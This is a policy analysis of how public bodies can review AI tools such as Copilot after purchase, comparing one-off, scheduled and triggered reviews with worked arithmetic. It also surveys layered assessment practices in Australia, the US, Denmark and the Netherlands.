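One-off assessment is the only approach that can stop a bad purchase. It looks useless in the table because the table covers only changes after the purchase. Continuous reassessment has no outright misses, but each of its results depends on what the reviewers do. A reviewer who copies last year's form will miss all five changes.

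Whether a review catches an AI feature added to existing software depends on how the organisation words its rules. Whitman (2025), in *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, says that at GSA, AI enhancements to existing IT tools trigger a new security authorisation. But the agency's later AI directive (GSA, 2026) repeats M-25-22's exclusion for common commercial products, so a new AI feature in an office suite could get a security check without anyone asking what staff will do with it.

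### A worked example

How much a delay matters depends on how often new uses appear. The inputs in this example are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The council signs a three-year contract for its assistant. Staff find 12 new uses a year at an even pace, and one in ten is high-impact. That makes 36 new uses, of which 3.6 are high-impact on average. The aim is to limit the total number of months these high-impact uses run before anybody reviews them.

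With a one-off assessment, nobody reviews the new uses. The average new use starts halfway through the contract and runs for 18 months, so the 3.6 new uses run unreviewed for a total of 3.6 × 18 = 64.8 months. With a yearly review, the average wait is 6 months and the total is 21.6 months. With a quarterly review, the average wait is 1.5 months and the total is 5.4 months.

A scheduled review can be combined with a trigger, such as an alert when a setting changes or a duty to report new tasks. If the trigger catches 60 per cent of new uses after half a month and the review catches the rest, the average wait with a yearly review falls to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.7 months, and the total falls to 9.7. With a quarterly review, the total is 3.2.

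In general:

unreviewed months = *N* × *h* × [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *R*/2]

*N* is the number of new uses during the contract, *h* the share that are high-impact, *p* the share that the trigger catches, *d* the delay in months before a triggered review, and *R* the number of months between scheduled reviews. If there are no scheduled reviews, *R* is the length of the contract. (The formula slightly overstates the total, because a scheduled review sometimes comes before the triggered one.)

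| Scheduled review | No trigger | Trigger catches 20% | Trigger catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 52.2 | 27.0 |
| Yearly | 21.6 | 17.6 | 9.7 |
| Quarterly | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

On these assumptions, even a trigger that catches 60 per cent of new uses does worse on its own than a yearly review, because the uses it misses run until the contract ends. A council that reviews yearly would need to add a trigger that catches about 82 per cent of new uses to match a quarterly review alone.

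The 20 per cent column is probably more accurate for a trigger that covers only settings and model versions, since staff can start many new tasks just by typing a request. Nobody seems to have measured the real share.

The other inputs are easier to check. Australia's Department of Finance (2026) released a list showing 34 active registered uses at the end of May 2026, with approvals starting in June 2025. That is nearly three times the assumed pace, even without the routine uses that the department approves in bulk. The approvals were also unevenly spaced, with four coming within ten days. US agencies classed about 12 per cent of their listed uses for 2025 as high-impact, though most of those were projects rather than tasks that somebody had found for an assistant.

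The assumption most likely to make the results look too good is that each scheduled review finds every new use. If each review finds only half of the uses still undiscovered, the total without a trigger rises from 21.6 to 39.6 months for yearly reviews, and from 5.4 to 14.4 months for quarterly ones. Quarterly reviews that find half would still have a lower total than yearly reviews that find every use.

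Counting months also treats all high-impact uses alike. A use that affects 400 claimants a month should be reviewed sooner than one that affects five, so the council might check the benefits department every quarter and the parks department once a year.

### What do the reviews and false alarms cost?

Suppose a scheduled review takes ten working days, which covers questions to each department, a sample of the logs and a rerun of the test cases. Yearly reviews then take 30 days over the contract and quarterly ones 120. Suppose also that somebody needs half a day to deal with each alarm from the trigger, and that there are three false alarms for every real one. A trigger that catches 60 per cent of the 36 new uses produces about 22 real alarms and 65 false ones, which take 43 days in all. (The full assessments of the high-impact uses come on top, whatever the method of finding them.)

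| Step | Extra working days | Unreviewed months avoided | Days per month avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start yearly reviews | 30 | 43.2 | 0.7 |
| Add the 60% trigger to yearly reviews | 43 | 11.9 | 3.6 |
| Replace yearly reviews with quarterly ones, without a trigger | 90 | 16.2 | 5.6 |
| Add the 60% trigger to quarterly reviews | 43 | 2.2 | 20 |

The first yearly reviews achieve a lot for the time they take, and the trigger is a sensible next addition if it works well. If it catches only 20 per cent of changes and raises just as many false alarms, each month avoided takes about nine days, and the council would do better to review more often. False alarms account for three quarters of the time the trigger takes, so a narrower trigger may be more useful than a sensitive one.

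Quarterly reviews plus the trigger take 163 days, and whether that is a lot depends on how many people use the assistant. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports an estimate by Gray Barrett of the State Department that its chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average. If that held for 100 council staff over 45 working weeks a year, they would save 3,600 working days during the contract, and the reviews would use up less than 5 per cent of the time saved. With ten staff, the reviews would use up 45 per cent. Barrett's figure is a rough estimate, but the comparison shows why small organisations have more reason to share the work.

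### Assess the platform once and the serious uses separately

The council would waste most of its effort if it gave every new use a full assessment. At ten days each, 36 uses would take 360 days. Several governments have moved towards a layered design instead. An organisation assesses the product once for everything that stays the same across uses, such as data handling and security. It then approves low-risk uses in bulk, under common conditions, and gives each high-impact use its own assessment. If assessing the product takes 30 days, sorting each low-risk use takes a quarter of a day and assessing each high-impact use takes ten days, the total falls to about 74 days.

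The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* to Australia's AI policy lets government bodies treat a general-purpose product such as Copilot as one complex use, with the precautions that its riskiest use requires. They can instead treat each use separately, with its own risk rating and responsible official. Treating the product as one use is simpler, but it applies the same controls to drafting an email as to advising on a benefit claim.

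Australia's Department of Finance comes close to the full layered design. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, the department approves AI products centrally and manages their risks for the whole organisation. It also gives standing approvals for low-risk uses, such as using Copilot to draft emails that contain information classified up to OFFICIAL. Staff who want to go beyond these uses must complete an impact assessment and register the use. The department rates each assessment low, medium or high. It rejects any use that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards, and defers any use whose remaining risk it does not understand well enough.

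IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes how the department's guidance sorts work largely by the sensitivity of the data. Staff may put only unofficial and non-sensitive official information into public chatbots. For sensitive or protected information, they need a registered use and the full Copilot licence, which runs inside the department's own systems. Employees can usually tell how a document is classified, so this rule is much easier to follow than one about "significant effects", but it can miss serious decisions based on harmless-looking data.

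The March 2026 guidance required staff who wanted to use personal information with Copilot to register the use, whereas the April draft required them to consult the privacy team. Consultation may protect claimants or employees just as well, provided the privacy team tells whoever keeps the register.

Some of the department's entries are also very broad. "Briefing and analysis support using AI" could cover almost anything a policy official does. The department has shown that a public body can run the low-risk part of the design, but since it says it does not use AI for administrative decisions, its experience provides little evidence of how well the design handles high-impact uses.

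GSA's approach covers high-impact uses more fully. According to Whitman, agencies can export test results from its USAi platform, so each office doesn't have to start testing from scratch. A safety team reviews every request to use AI. High-impact uses also need an impact statement, a plan for independent evaluation and results from real-world tests before deployment. Systems in regular use must be re-registered every year, and a use must be reassessed after a security or privacy incident. GSA's earlier *AI compliance plan* (2025) required a member of the safety team to summarise each proposed use in their own words and present it to colleagues. This takes time, but it is hard to do without understanding the proposal.

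### One assessment for a whole government

Denmark has shared the platform assessment across its central government. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) is a data protection assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot by the state's finance agency (Økonomistyrelsen) and its IT service (Statens It), which has about 42,000 users. It covers three general uses: help with internal work such as summarising reports, an internal support chat on topics such as holiday rules, and help with citizens' cases, including drafting letters and decisions.

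The two agencies exclude automated decisions, profiling and any service in which citizens talk to Copilot directly. They also exclude sensitive fields such as criminal cases, asylum and many cases about children. Connections to outside case systems need a separate assessment. An authority must add its own legal and risk analysis before going beyond these limits.

Even an authority that stays within the limits has to complete the shared document. It must describe the personal data it will process and the legal basis for processing it, restrict who can see the data, set its own rules for staff, and plan how to stop using Copilot if the terms or functions change for the worse. The list of 11 risks includes purpose drift, under the name "scope creep". The agencies judge the overall risk low to medium once the safeguards are in place.

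This is a good model for sharing work, though it groups uses more broadly than the layered design suggests. The same document covers drafting a decision about a citizen and summarising a report, and much depends on how carefully each authority fills in its own part. The shared document also goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 version reflects Microsoft's terms only up to 27 September 2025.

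NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* is a lighter option, a data protection assessment that local organisations can adapt. It advises them to consider separate assessments for specific uses because the risk varies.

### When somebody sorts a use wrongly

Layering saves time only because most uses skip the full assessment, so a wrong rating can do more damage than a slow review. In the worked example, if the council wrongly cleared one in four high-impact uses and never reopened them, 0.9 uses would run unreviewed for an average of 18 months, or 16.2 months in total. That is three times the total for a quarterly review without such errors. The clinical chat tools at Veterans Affairs show how easily a use can be wrongly rated.

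California has a partial remedy. State bodies fill in the first part of the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) for every generative AI system, and the second part only if the risk is moderate or high. They must submit a case to the department whatever the risk level, and the department can audit those rated low. A council could audit a random sample of ten uses rated low-risk each year, which would take a few days' work.

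### Are there enough people to do this?

There seem to be no published figures for how many staff hours an AI impact assessment takes, but page counts give a rough idea. The Danish assessment is 245 pages long. *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (Yacomine, 2024), a first draft on Copilot at the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, is 169. Both include a good deal of background and standard text. Even so, few councils could produce such a document for one product, let alone repeat it every quarter.

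Evidence on staffing is patchy, but most of it suggests a shortage. FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the IRS lost 63 employees who had been working on AI to staff cuts, while it had 126 active AI uses. Some of the 63 presumably built systems and never reviewed any, so the number of reviewers lost is probably smaller. The Federation of American Scientists warns that US agencies now have to build more of their own governance, and that smaller agencies may struggle, including some whose systems most affect people on low incomes. Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress, said that her staff often receive more proposals for AI experiments than they can support.

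At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. Will reports that Rojas would let agents work without a person only with minimal privileges, a sound risk framework and continuous network monitoring. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event still favoured human checks.

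Rojas was talking about people who check an AI's work, not those who review impact assessments. But an assessor may have accepted a tool on the understanding that caseworkers would check its output. A large staff cut can remove that safeguard, so it should reopen the assessment, just as a new permission should.

His proposed replacement also covers only some of the risk. Network monitoring can detect that an agent has opened a file it should not have, but not that a summary left out a claimant's disability.

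### Should the supplier or the buyer pay?

Suppliers already do part of the work. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) gives public bodies a template with sample answers and baseline information about the product. Customers must add their own details, risks, safeguards and approvals, because the assessment concerns their specific use.

That division is right in principle, because each side does the part it knows best. If every customer investigated where Copilot stores data, the public would pay for the same work many times over. One investigation by the supplier is cheaper than thousands by customers, even though the supplier will probably recover its costs through the price.

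Suppliers have an interest in giving a reassuring answer, which is a reason for a public body to check their part of the assessment on behalf of many buyers. In the Netherlands, the justice ministry's team for managing large suppliers and SURF, the IT cooperative for education and research, published a joint assessment of Copilot in December 2024 that found four high risks. Privacy Company describes a follow-up in which SURF planned to reassess Copilot after six months, once Microsoft had made the changes it had announced. De Ranitz (2026), who works for Microsoft, writes in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that by May 2026 a reassessment had found all four risks mitigated or reduced. This is the supplier's account, but a single school would have had little chance of getting Microsoft to change anything.

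The Federation of American Scientists points out that when many governments buy under one contract, they save effort but are all locked into the same terms. A shared assessment has a similar drawback, since every authority that relies on it inherits its mistakes.

After the purchase, it would be fair for whoever makes a change to pay for the review. A supplier that replaces a model could credit buyers for the days they spend retesting. The buyer should still run the tests itself, because a supplier that had the test cases could tune the new model to pass them. M-25-21 encourages agencies to guard against such tuning.

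The buyer chooses the new uses, so the buyer should pay for those reviews. Within the council, though, the money should come from a central budget. If the benefits department had to give up ten days of its own staff time for every high-impact use it reported, its officers would have a good reason not to report any.
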